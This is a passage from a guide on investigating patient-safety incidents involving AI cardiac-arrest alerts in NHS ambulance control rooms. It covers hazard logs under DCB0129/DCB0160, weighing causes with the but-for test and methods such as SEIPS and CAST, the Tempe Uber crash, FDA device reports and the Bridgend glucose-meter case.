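The same product can be safer at one trust than at another. The best recent evidence comes from hospital software for prescribing drugs and recording doses. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* cites a national testing programme in which trusts with the same manufacturer's system differed markedly in how well it protected patients from prescribing risks. Local settings and upkeep strongly influenced that protection, more than the manufacturer's design did. One trust had adapted its adult settings for children without clearly understanding the dangers. A four-year-old girl then received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant on five occasions in one weekend, and a scan showed a new bleed in her brain.

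An ambulance trust makes comparable decisions when it introduces AI alerts.

| Decision | What investigators should ask for | What would suggest that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The figures managers had when they chose it, and what they told staff | Managers raised it after complaints about false alerts, without estimating how many more arrests the tool would miss |
| Training | The course content, and who on the shift had taken it | The call handler had received only an email about the tool |
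| Staffing | Calls waiting and clinicians on duty at the time | Staff were supposed to consult a clinician about doubtful alerts, and none was free |
| Accents and languages | Test results for callers in the trust's own area | The supplier had tested the tool only in another country |
| Updates | Who accepted the last one, and on what evidence | The supplier installed it overnight and nobody at the trust knew |

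NHS Pathways, the script call handlers follow, is a fair benchmark for training on an AI tool. NHS England requires staff to complete training for every new release, and providers must audit calls each month, including how well call handlers probe. If a trust accepted that routine for the script but gave staff only one briefing when it launched the AI tool, investigators can ask why.

Language testing needs particular attention because the supplier may not have trained or tested its system on speech like that of the trust's callers. In 2022, Sujan and colleagues reported that Corti had trained its system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing British English. A trust can realistically ask for local testing. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues spoke to a maker of breast-screening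 AI that runs its model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary.

A bad decision may have played no part in the incident. Suppose the trust never tested the software on local accents, but the transcript of the husband's call is accurate. The trust still needs to do the testing, and the report should record the omission as a danger to future patients, not as a cause of the missing alert.

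### DCB0129 and DCB0160

In England, a trust should have written down most of these decisions already, because two NHS standards require it. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Each organisation needs a clinical safety officer, who leads the work on risk. The officer keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients and the control for each. The officer then uses the log to build the clinical safety case.

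A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers. But Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards In the National Health* that every trust needs its own assessment under DCB0160, because the risks depend on where and how people use the product. The clinical safety officer sets out the remaining risk, and the trust's executives decide whether to accept it.

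Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. Sujan and colleagues contrast them with approaches that treat a product as safe once it meets certain technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case has to show that the organisation has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough. Makers of AI can lose sight of this. Both companies that Laher and colleagues consulted relied mostly on performance figures as evidence of safety, and one found it hard to separate performance from safety. Two companies are a tiny sample, but investigators should look out for the same habit, because a sensitivity of 84% doesn't show what call handlers do when no alert appears.

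The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately cover AI, and that suppliers now release small, frequent software updates instead of occasional large ones. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official page for DCB0160, still listed the standard as active in July 2026 and said the consultation would end on 11 September. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and its approach to revising the standards.

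NHS bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, which is a weaker duty than a duty to comply, although the NHS Standard Contract also requires them. Under newer legislation, revised versions could bind both trusts and IT suppliers. According to HSSIB, the notices that give the standards their legal force will lapse after July 2027. An investigator should therefore check which version and duty applied on the date of the incident.

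### Reading the hazard log after an incident

To find out whether the trust had foreseen the hazard, investigators should ask for the hazard log as it stood before the incident, since someone may have improved it afterwards. An entry for "software misses a cardiac arrest" is relevant but may not be enough, because the danger in the husband's case may have been that the call handler took the empty screen as reassurance. A trust launching such a tool in 2026 could have foreseen a call like his, because the Copenhagen service had already published what callers said in the arrests its model missed. If the hazard isn't in the log, investigators should find out who took part in the hazard workshop, because a group without a call handler could easily overlook it.

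If the trust did foresee the hazard, the next step is to examine the control. The entries below are invented.

| Control in the hazard log | Was it a genuine safeguard? | Did it work on the day? |
|---|---|---|
| The call handler will check | Barely, because an empty screen doesn't prompt anyone to check | No, the call handler moved on to the medical history |
| Training explains that the tool misses some arrests | Partly, because staff never practised with a silent tool | No, most colleagues thought it caught nearly every arrest |
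| A status light shows when the tool isn't running | Yes, if someone has tested it with each type of fault | No, the light stayed green when the audio link failed |
| Staff compare alerts with crew findings every month | Yes, but only for later patients | No, nobody had done it since March |

The control "the call handler will check" deserves the most suspicion. In the 2019 Copenhagen study, call handlers also missed 136 of the 146 arrests that the software missed, whereas their overall recognition rate would suggest about 40. This weakness can be hard to see in a log that lists the protocol, the training and professional judgement as separate controls, because all of them depend on one person noticing the same thing.

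Investigators can use call records, interviews and tests to check whether a control worked on the day of the incident. For example, they could cut the audio link to a spare workstation and see whether the status light changes.

### When the trust lacked the means to do this work

The trust may not have a safety case. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital systems they used and how many had safety cases under the two standards. Where organisations gave an answer, 17.3% of the systems had both documents and 70.1% had neither. Eight ambulance trusts supplied usable figures. The median trust had both documents for about 26% of its systems, and the range was from none to 92%. These figures cover all kinds of digital tool and don't measure the quality of the documents. A trust without a safety case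 may still have checked its software carefully, but it will struggle to prove that it did.

HSSIB's prescribing report helps explain the gaps. It found that responsibility for checking the software fell largely on individual hospital trusts, some of which lacked the resources, skills and expertise. Manufacturers assessed their own compliance to join an NHS purchasing framework. Clinical safety officers could be short of time, and digital safety teams sometimes worked separately from patient safety teams. Nobody at national level enforced the standards. Some NHS England staff thought the CQC was responsible for enforcement, but were still unsure after asking it. In *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), HSSIB's investigator Clare Crowley said that not all trusts had "the capacity, capability or support they need".

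The trusts also had trouble learning from incidents. HSSIB found 127 reports in the national database of incidents attributed to prescribing software, but many were incomplete or unclear about what had happened. The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received no Yellow Card reports about such software. A hospital pharmacist reported in 2019 that staff were confusing penicillin with penicillamine, a different drug, when they recorded allergies, but the national alert didn't come until 2025, after at least one death.

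HSSIB studied acute hospitals, so this is indirect evidence about ambulance services. Ambulance services run far fewer digital systems, typically about 13 each in Oskrochi and colleagues' data, but they are unlikely to find assessment easier than hospitals do. Hospitals have used prescribing software for years, whereas hardly anyone in a UK ambulance trust has experience of assessing a model that listens to live calls.

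Investigators writing up a poor hazard log should ask how many hours the clinical safety officer had to maintain it, and whether the executives who approved the launch knew. "The clinical safety officer did not update the log" may be accurate, but it explains little if that officer had half a day a week to cover every system in the trust. Ambulance services that buy the same product could share an officer and a basic list of hazards, then add their own. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a similar proposal from researchers, who want the NHS to identify standard hazards and make staff more aware of incidents.

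### Reopening the log and the safety case

The clinical safety officer should reopen the hazard log within days of a serious incident, without waiting for the final report. The officer may need to add a hazard or correct the estimated frequency of a known one. If the log rates a missed arrest as a yearly event but the control room has one every two or three days, the executives accepted a risk that nobody had properly described to them.

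The officer must then check whether the safety case still holds. Removing "the call handler will check" as a control might leave an important hazard with no safeguard. The trust would need to add one, such as an on-screen message when the software can't understand the caller, and test it before the executives approve the revised case. The trust should also tell the supplier about the incident, because DCB0129 requires the supplier to keep managing risks that its customers report, and other services may be relying on the same safety case.

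### Whether to switch the tool off

Somebody has to decide quickly whether the alerts should stay on during the investigation. As a rough estimate, a tool as accurate as Copenhagen's would flag about 711 arrests in 100,000 calls a year. If the 2.6-point gain in recognition in the randomised trial was not due to chance, the alerts would lead to about 18 more recognised arrests a year. Switching them off for two weeks would then leave less than one more arrest unrecognised on average, or about two at the top of the trial's range.

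Suppose that a faulty update makes the tool miss half the arrests it used to flag. Its remaining alerts still help call handlers recognise about nine more arrests a year. But they no longer see an alert for about 355 arrests that the tool used to flag, and in the trial they recognised about 90% of such arrests unaided. If the lack of an alert reassures them enough to lower that rate by 2.6 points, the tool does as much harm as good. Nobody has measured this effect, which could be zero or much larger than that. A working tool is less dangerous because it mostly misses arrests that call handlers would have missed anyway, while a broken one can also miss arrests they would have recognised.

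Switching the tool off briefly is usually safer if the trust suspects a new fault and can't tell how far it extends, or if call handlers can't see whether the software is running. If the number of alerts is normal, nothing has changed recently and the call resembles others the tool is known to miss, the trust has better reason to leave it on and remind staff what an empty screen means. If a switch-off lasts for months, the trust needs to decide again whether to continue it, because the benefit lost keeps growing.

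The trust may also be able to go back to the previous version, once the supplier has preserved the faulty one as evidence, or run the software with its alerts hidden, as in the Copenhagen trial. Hiding the alerts would let the trust learn how the tool was performing without exposing patients to its mistakes, but patients would also lose any benefit.

The safety case should name someone on every shift who can switch off the alerts, and describe what would justify doing so, because a fault may come to light at any hour. A call handler who doesn't know the alerts are off may be falsely reassured when none appear, so every workstation should show that they are off and supervisors should tell each incoming shift. Before the alerts return, the trust should test the repaired version on a fixed set of past cardiac arrests, check that a test alert appears on the control room's own screens, and have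 the executives approve the revised safety case.

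## How are several causes weighed in a single case?

After a patient dies, the family, the supplier and the press will often ask whether the software or a person was to blame. Investigators may be unable to choose, because one cause in a control room usually takes effect through another. Suppose an alert appears in the call about the snoring husband and the call handler closes it. With a better script, the call handler might have picked up the snoring before the alert appeared. A stricter rule might have made the call handler ask again about the husband's breathing. Even without that rule, the call handler might have paused if there had been fewer false alerts that week. Any one of these changes could have prevented the delay. Investigators who settle for "human error" leave the other causes uncorrected, and those causes could affect later patients.

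### The but-for test

The simplest way to check whether a factor mattered is to imagine the same call without it. If the harm would not have happened, the factor made a difference.

Investigators have to specify the alternative they are imagining. "But for the call handler's decision" is too vague, because the call handler could have closed the alert ten seconds later, which would have changed nothing, or asked about the husband's breathing again, which might have changed a lot. Investigators also have to say which harm they mean. A PSIRF learning response can't rule on whether the patient would have lived, so a trust should apply the but-for test to the delay before the first chest compression.

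The test of imagining one cause removed goes wrong when two causes were each enough on their own. Suppose the audio link to the software fails 40 seconds into a call, and a replay with the full audio shows that the model would have scored the call below the alert threshold anyway. A working link would not have produced an alert, and neither would a better model that still lost the audio. An investigator who considers the causes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Imagining causes removed in pairs as well avoids this mistake. Four causes make only six pairs, so this needn't take long.

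The test also works poorly when causes matter only together. Suppose the script records snoring as breathing, and a local rule lets staff close an alert whenever the script records breathing. CPR would have started sooner with either a better script or a stricter rule, so by this test each accounts for the whole delay. An investigator would have no basis for attributing 60% of the delay to the script and 40% to the rule.

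The test also does not rank causes. It even picks out things nobody could sensibly change, such as the wife's use of the word "snoring". Investigators still have to judge which causes somebody could reasonably have dealt with, and which of those put the most other patients at risk.

### The Tempe investigation

The best public model of a finding that covers software, operator and company together comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*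 (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's own records.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact.

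The investigation then put several but-for questions to a real test:

| What if... | How anyone knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had been watching the road? | Braking tests and checks of what she could have seen | She would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash |
| Uber had left the car's built-in emergency braking on? | Volvo, the carmaker, simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk | The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in three |
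| The car had run Uber's software from six months later? | Uber simulated the crash | The car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her |

Volvo and Uber both had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British test centre Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard Volvo with its braking system active either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot.

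So at least three different changes would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails). The list also included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

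The but-for tests don't justify putting the operator first, since the car's own braking would have helped wherever she was looking. The 19 findings are a better model for an ambulance trust than the statement of probable cause. They record that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and that it had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. On this trip the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A supervisor who watched such recordings could have discovered the problem before anyone died, much as a trust could learn from its own logs how quickly staff close alerts.

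### Macrae's framework

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, examined 48 public documents about the crash, including press investigations and Uber's own safety reviews, and sorted the causes into five sources of risk. The last column of the table applies each source to an AI alert.

| Source of risk | A pattern that Macrae describes | How it might appear in a control room |
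|---|---|---|
| Structural (how the parts depend on one another) | One failure sets off the next | The software mishears "snoring", the score stays low, and the empty screen reassures the call handler |
| Organisational | Staff can't see what the automation is doing | Nothing on the screen shows that the software has stopped |
| Technological | A technical feature hides a danger | After a dropped connection, the software discards what it heard before |
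| Epistemic (what people know and don't know) | Experience builds up faster than anyone can learn from it | The tool gives 280 alerts a month, and nobody compares them with what crews found |
| Cultural | Effort goes into a narrow public measure | Managers announce how many arrests the tool has flagged and don't count the ones it missed |

The framework is useful mainly as a reminder of what to ask. A team of clinicians and engineers will probably cover the technological row without help, but might not think to ask what managers chose to count. The framework doesn't weigh one cause against another, and Macrae calls it provisional because it comes from a single accident.

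*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), by the same researcher, extends the framework to include sources of resilience. It draws on interviews with 35 people who develop, use or regulate AI in English healthcare. The interviews ended in August 2021 and often concerned software that reads medical images. Neither study tested whether using the framework improves investigators' findings.

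### SEIPS, AcciMap and CAST

Accident investigators spent much of the last century looking for one root cause. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) traces the change from the domino model of 1931, in which each event causes the next, to methods that look for causes throughout an organisation and beyond it. An ambulance trust could use any of the following three methods.

NHS England endorses SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, and bases its PSIRF tools on it, though trusts may use other methods. SEIPS divides a workplace into six elements: the people, their tasks, their tools and technology, their physical surroundings, the organisation, and the world outside it. For a closed alert, investigators might record a tired call handler, a frightened caller who needed constant attention, a tool that is usually wrong, a noisy room, an unclear local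 rule and a national script. This list explains little until investigators work out how the elements affected one another, for example how a run of false alerts and the effort of keeping the caller talking together made the call handler more likely to close the alert quickly.

AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a chart that arranges causes by level. Equipment and front-line actions go at the bottom, with managers and the company above them, and regulators and government at the top. Arrows show how a decision at one level affected events at another. In the husband's case, one arrow might run from the national body that approved a yes-or-no question about breathing to the call handler who recorded "yes". Another might run from the managers who chose the alert threshold, through the number of false alerts, to the habit of closing them. AcciMap is therefore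 good at showing how people who took no part in the call influenced what happened.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) comes from the American engineer Nancy Leveson. The blog post *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the principle behind it: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Investigators draw a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for instructions or feedback that were missing, wrong or late. In a control room, call handlers decide what to do about each alert, but they may never hear whether the alerts they closed were correct. Managers set the threshold, but may have no count of missed cases. These gaps don't appear on a timeline because nothing happens when feedback fails to arrive. CAST is the most likely of the three methods to reveal them.

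### How far analysts agree

Two competent investigators can use the same method on the same case and draw different maps. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), researchers trained 30 safety practitioners and asked them to analyse the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart. They supplied the contributory factors in advance, so the participants only had to sort and connect them. The researchers then compared the answers of ten experienced participants with one another. The percentages below give the typical share of one analyst's choices that another had also made. The researchers considered anything above 80% acceptable.

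| Method | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Put each factor at the right level | 57% |
| AcciMap | Draw the links between factors | 27% |
| CAST | Match each factor to a control or feedback | 61% |
| CAST | Say what kind of failure it was | 56% |

Participants were also inconsistent when they repeated the AcciMap analysis, reproducing only 36% of their own links on average. Real investigators would probably agree less than this, because they have to find the factors themselves. The participants were given the factors, and the CAST group also received a finished control diagram.

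Other studies also found that analysts differ over the causes of the same incident. Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four published analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes in the two CAST analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%, according to the summary in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. The same summary covers a healthcare study in which three teams drew AcciMaps of one incident and found 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more about the front line than about the organisation. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021) compared newly trained practitioners with experts and found only a weak to moderate match. None of these studies tested SEIPS.

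Researchers also disagree about which method to prefer. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) compared methods on the Tempe crash, using theoretical and practical criteria, and recommended AcciMap for road collisions. The 2023 study favoured CAST because analysts agreed more when they used it, and suggested it especially for people who work alone or in small teams. For an ambulance trust, it seems sensible to start with SEIPS, which its investigators already know, and add a CAST diagram to look for missing feedback.

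The choice of method probably matters less than having two people map the links between causes separately. They shouldn't simply merge their maps, because that would keep both people's mistakes. If only one of them has drawn an arrow from false alerts to the quick click, they should test that link by interviewing colleagues or checking the logs, and leave it out of the findings if nothing supports it.

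### An invented case from start to finish

The following case and its figures are invented. The case extends the call about the snoring husband. The ambulance crew found him in cardiac arrest, and he later died in hospital. The investigators have checked that the clocks agree to within a second.

| Seconds after pick-up | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The call handler asks whether he is breathing, and his wife says he is snoring |
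| 56 | The call handler records "yes", because the script allows only yes or no |
| 70 | An alert for cardiac arrest appears, with a score of 0.86 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| 74 | The call handler closes the alert and asks about his medical history |
| 190 | The wife says the snoring has stopped and his lips are blue |
| 194 | The call handler asks about his breathing again |
| 230 | The first chest compression |

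The first compression came 36 seconds after the call handler asked about breathing for the second time. If the call handler had asked at second 74 and the next steps had taken just as long, the first compression would have come at second 110. The investigators therefore need to explain a delay of about 120 seconds.

The investigators replay the call 20 times, and the software produces an alert between seconds 69 and 72 every time. The software worked as designed, and a test on the same workstation shows that the alert was easy to see.

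Next, 20 colleagues who know nothing about the case take the same call from an actor. Fourteen close the alert and carry on, and six ask about breathing again. Among all similar staff, the share who would close it is probably between 46% and 88%, so the call handler's response was not unusual.

The trust's records help to explain why. In the previous three months the control room received 847 alerts, of which 178, or 21%, were right. The last four that this call handler saw were all false. When 79% of alerts are false, four in a row will be false about 39% of the time, so many colleagues will have had the same experience.

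Under the local rule, staff "may close an alert if the caller's answers do not support it". The rule doesn't require them to ask anything first. In the hazard log, the risk of a call handler dismissing a correct alert is rated as rare, and the control is "call handler will repeat the breathing question". The managers who approved the launch relied on that step, but nobody had put it into the rule or the training.

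To test whether the missing rule would have made a difference, the investigators brief 20 other colleagues to repeat the breathing question before closing any alert, then give them the same call. Seventeen ask again, compared with six in the first group. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand.

The investigators can now set out the four possible causes side by side. High confidence means that a record or a repeated test settles the point, moderate confidence means that a simulation or a close comparison supports it, and low confidence means that it is plausible but untested.

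| Possible cause | Evidence | But for this, would compressions have started sooner? | Confidence | Safety action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A visible alert at second 70, repeated in all 20 replays, but 79% of alerts are false | There was no missing or late alert to correct. Fewer false alerts might have made the call handler pause | High that the software did not malfunction, low on the effect of false alerts | No repair. Study whether staff respond differently when more alerts are right |
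| Call handler | Closed the alert after four seconds, as 14 of 20 colleagues did and as the rule allowed | Yes, by about 120 seconds, if the call handler had asked again | High | Support for the call handler, and no individual retraining |
| Protocol | The script turned "snoring" into "yes" | Probably. A question about noisy breathing could have led to compressions at about second 92 | Moderate | Ask the script's owner for a noisy-breathing question |
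| Organisation | The hazard log relied on a second check that the rule didn't require | Probably. With the rule, 17 of 20 colleagues asked again | Moderate | Make the alert box ask about breathing before it closes, and check a sample of closed alerts every month |

The but-for test gives its clearest answer for the call handler's action, and the investigators should say so. This doesn't show that the call handler made an error, because most colleagues did the same and the trust permitted it. The supplier could truthfully say that the alert worked and the call handler dismissed it, but a reader who saw only that statement would conclude that the remedy was for the call handler to be more careful.

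The protocol and the rule deserve priority because they affect more patients. A better breathing question would help on every call, including those where the software gives no alert. A change to the alert box would help only when an alert appears, but the trust can make it without waiting for a national body. The finding might read:

Chest compressions began about two minutes later than they could have. The script recorded the patient's snoring as breathing. The software then gave a timely alert, but the call handler closed it. The local rule allowed this, and most colleagues did the same in a test. A question about noisy breathing, or a rule to repeat the breathing question before closing an alert, would probably have prevented most of the delay. The hazard log assumed that staff were already repeating the question.

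### The same case without an alert

In a variant of this case, the model's score peaks at 0.74, so no alert appears during the call or in any of the 20 replays. Everything else stays the same.

The investigators should check what an alert would have achieved, even though the software now appears to be the cause. They ask another 20 colleagues to take the call with no alert, and two of them ask about breathing a second time. Together with the earlier results, this shows how many out of 20 asked again in each situation.

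| | No rule to repeat the question | Rule to repeat the question before closing an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2 | About 2, because there is no alert to close |
| Alert | 6 | 17 |

With an alert but no rule, four more colleagues asked again, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in four. The rule without an alert would have had no effect. With both, 17 asked again. The missing alert and the missing rule were therefore each nearly enough to maintain the delay on their own, and an investigator who tested them only one at a time might dismiss both. If the supplier improved the model but the trust didn't change its rule, most patients like this one would probably still wait.

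The investigators change their finding about the software from "gave a timely alert" to "gave no alert, and would probably have helped only if staff had also had to repeat the breathing question". They still have to establish whether the miss was a malfunction, an expected error or the result of a weak specification. The call handler had no warning to dismiss and did what 18 of 20 colleagues did.

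The script is now the strongest finding, because a question about noisy breathing would probably have revealed this arrest with or without the software. The relevant entry in the hazard log is now the one for a missed case, but the investigators should still report the gap in the rule because it could endanger future patients.

### When the evidence can't decide

Sometimes the records that would settle the matter no longer exist. Suppose the supplier has deleted its logs, and nobody can tell whether the software was not running during the husband's call or was running and missed the arrest.

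Investigators can still say which explanation is more likely if they know how often each kind of failure happens. Suppose the model misses 16% of arrests and the software fails to process one call in 500. If an arrest call produced no alert and the reason is unknown, a miss by the model is about 80 times as likely as a processing failure. But if the software analysed only 75% of calls, as in the Copenhagen trial, it would be about twice as likely that the call wasn't analysed as that the model missed the arrest. These calculations assume that the software fails to process arrest calls as often as other calls. Investigators should state that assumption and describe their conclusion as probable.

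The NTSB report on Tempe words its findings according to how certain they are. It says that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to react, and that drugs "possibly" explain why Herzberg crossed in front of the car. The investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop, so they listed these possibilities without choosing one. They also could not determine how she had reached the median from which she set out. The report also states plainly what it rules out, such as a mechanical fault in the car.

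A trust should take particular care with the phrase "no fault found", because it could describe two different situations. The investigators may have replayed the call on the right version and found that the software performed as specified, which is evidence that it worked. Or the supplier may have been unable to produce that version, in which case the investigators have no evidence either way and the report should say so.

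Missing evidence also tends to count against the call handler. The trust nearly always has the call recording and a record of what the handler clicked, while the supplier's logs are easier to lose. A team that writes only about what it can prove will therefore write mostly about the call handler. One safeguard is to give each of the four possible causes its own paragraph, even if, for one cause, the team can report only who held the evidence and when they deleted it.

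The trust doesn't have to wait for certainty before it acts. In this example, a light that shows whether the software is running would help if the software had stopped, and a better breathing question would help in either case. Retraining the model would help only if the model had missed the arrest, so that can wait for a check on similar calls. A finding for this case might read:

> The software gave no alert. We could not establish whether it was running, because the supplier had deleted the logs before we asked for them. The model more likely missed the arrest, since the software rarely fails to process a call at this trust. We will reopen this finding if the supplier recovers the logs, or if tests show that the model usually detects arrests like this one.

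## How have past incidents been attributed, and who is legally responsible?

The largest public record of incidents with medical AI is MAUDE, the database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices. Researchers have searched it several times to find out whether the device or its user was at fault. An ambulance trust should treat their findings with caution, partly because manufacturers write most of the reports.

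### What the American device reports show

The review *From model failure to system harm*, published in September 2026, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. The reports date from 2015 to October 2021, and 16% of them described actual harm. The analysts separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
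|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How someone used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. The way reports reach the database probably explains some of the difference, so it may not mean that users are the greater danger. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions even if nobody was hurt, but a person who misreads a result without consequences has little reason to tell anyone. Harmless use problems are therefore probably missing from the database.

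The device figures also provide little information about AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and many of the problems were mechanical, such as broken parts or a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly. The analysts attributed only 25 reports to an error in the algorithm. The 266 reports covered 25 products, none of which analysed emergency calls.

Some of the use problems are still relevant to AI alerts. Five people used a home ECG device while having heart attacks, and it reported a normal heart rhythm. The device could detect certain rhythm disorders but not heart attacks, as its instructions explained. One person put off seeking care because, in their words, "it said nothing was wrong". The manufacturer attributed all five cases to use error. These people did use the device for something it couldn't do, but that doesn't explain why they all misunderstood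 the result in the same way. A supplier could also blame use error if a call handler took an empty screen to mean that the patient was not in cardiac arrest.

### When a report is too thin to classify

Incident reports often don't show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about devices that contain AI. The problem was potentially related to the AI in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell.

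In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and measured how much information was missing from the reports. None recorded where the event happened, and 32% had no date. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

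The categories also fit AI badly. Each report has to be classed as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% were classed as malfunctions. A model that performs worse for callers with a certain accent, or gets slowly worse as its callers change, hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Even death, the simplest category, can mislead. Both reports in it concerned people who had used the same blood glucose monitor, and nobody thought the monitor was responsible for either death.

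More than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices. Babic and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that those products are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used them, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The total also depends heavily on how researchers match reports to devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices and counts 489 events, including 30 injuries and one death.

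Recalls are better documented, but analyses disagree about the main reason for them. MedTech Dive reported in August 2025 on a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Among the recalled devices, the most common problem in safety reports was how people used them (12 devices), followed by software (11) and wrong output (10).

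Ren and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that use problems most often triggered recalls. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported a use problem with a device and whether the manufacturer had recalled it, so the recall could have been for something else. The order could also easily be due to chance, since the counts were 12, 11 and 10 devices.

An ambulance trust can't use any of these studies as a benchmark for its own rate, and investigators can't use the split between device and use problems to decide a particular case. If 93% of reported problems are device problems, that doesn't make it 93% likely that the software was at fault when a call handler missed a cardiac arrest. The reports are more useful as a list of things that have gone wrong elsewhere. An investigator who finds nothing similar in the database has learned very little, which became important in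 a criminal trial in Wales.

### The Bridgend glucose-meter case

In 2012 and 2013, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh were nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend. Prosecutors accused them of making up blood glucose readings, Cahill for six patients and Pugh for four. The readings were in the patients' paper notes, but the hospital's computer system had no record of them. The case is the best documented British example of healthcare staff being blamed because of device data that turned out to be unreliable, although it did not involve AI.

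*R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017), the judge's published ruling, describes how the system should have worked. A nurse scanned her staff barcode with a handheld meter to identify herself, then scanned the patient's barcode and tested a drop of blood. She wrote the result in the paper notes. The meter also stored the result until somebody placed the meter in a dock, which sent the result to a database called PrecisionWeb. Abbott, an American company, made both the meter and the database. If a reading was on paper but not in the database, investigators inferred that the nurse had never done the test.

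They found many such gaps. About 70 nurses came under suspicion, according to *Misunderstanding IT* (2018) by Thimbleby, a computer scientist who gave evidence for the defence. The BBC's *Investigation led to hospital changes* reports that 15 nurses were suspended during the health board's own investigation. The police compared the paper notes with around 150,000 computer records. They considered whether nurses had copied numbers down wrongly, but never whether the computer system had lost data.

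The prosecution thought so many nurses with the same gaps must have acted deliberately and together. Thimbleby thought a fault that affected everybody was more likely. He suggests that suspicion may have grown one nurse at a time, so that each new name seemed to fit the pattern. If the gaps for all 70 nurses had come to light on the same day, somebody might have checked the computers first.

The prosecution also argued that the equipment was sound because nobody had reported similar problems to national databases. But Thimbleby found published research in which staff at other hospitals described the same problems with the same meters. They had not reported the problems to the regulator.

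The experts examined the system step by step, partly before the trial and partly after the jury had been sworn in.

| What the investigators had assumed | What the examination showed |
|---|---|
| Every test reached the main database | The system diverted results it couldn't process to a separate "reject folder" |
| No record under the patient's name meant no test | A nurse who scanned her own badge twice still got a valid reading, but a search for the patient would not find it |
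| The data given to the experts were complete | The first two copies left out the reject folder |
| Nobody had altered the data | A support specialist from Abbott had moved rejected results into the main database and kept no notes |

Scanning a badge twice was common. Thimbleby counted about 700 instances, involving a quarter of the staff IDs in the database. The prosecution planned to use the practice as evidence of bad character. The hospital could have set the system to require a valid patient ID, but had not. The nurses did not know that the database rejected results recorded this way.

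Both experts accepted that the meters were probably reliable. The problems were with the database. It ran on an underpowered server that needed regular restarts, and it could reject results when the hospital's network gave a computer a new address.

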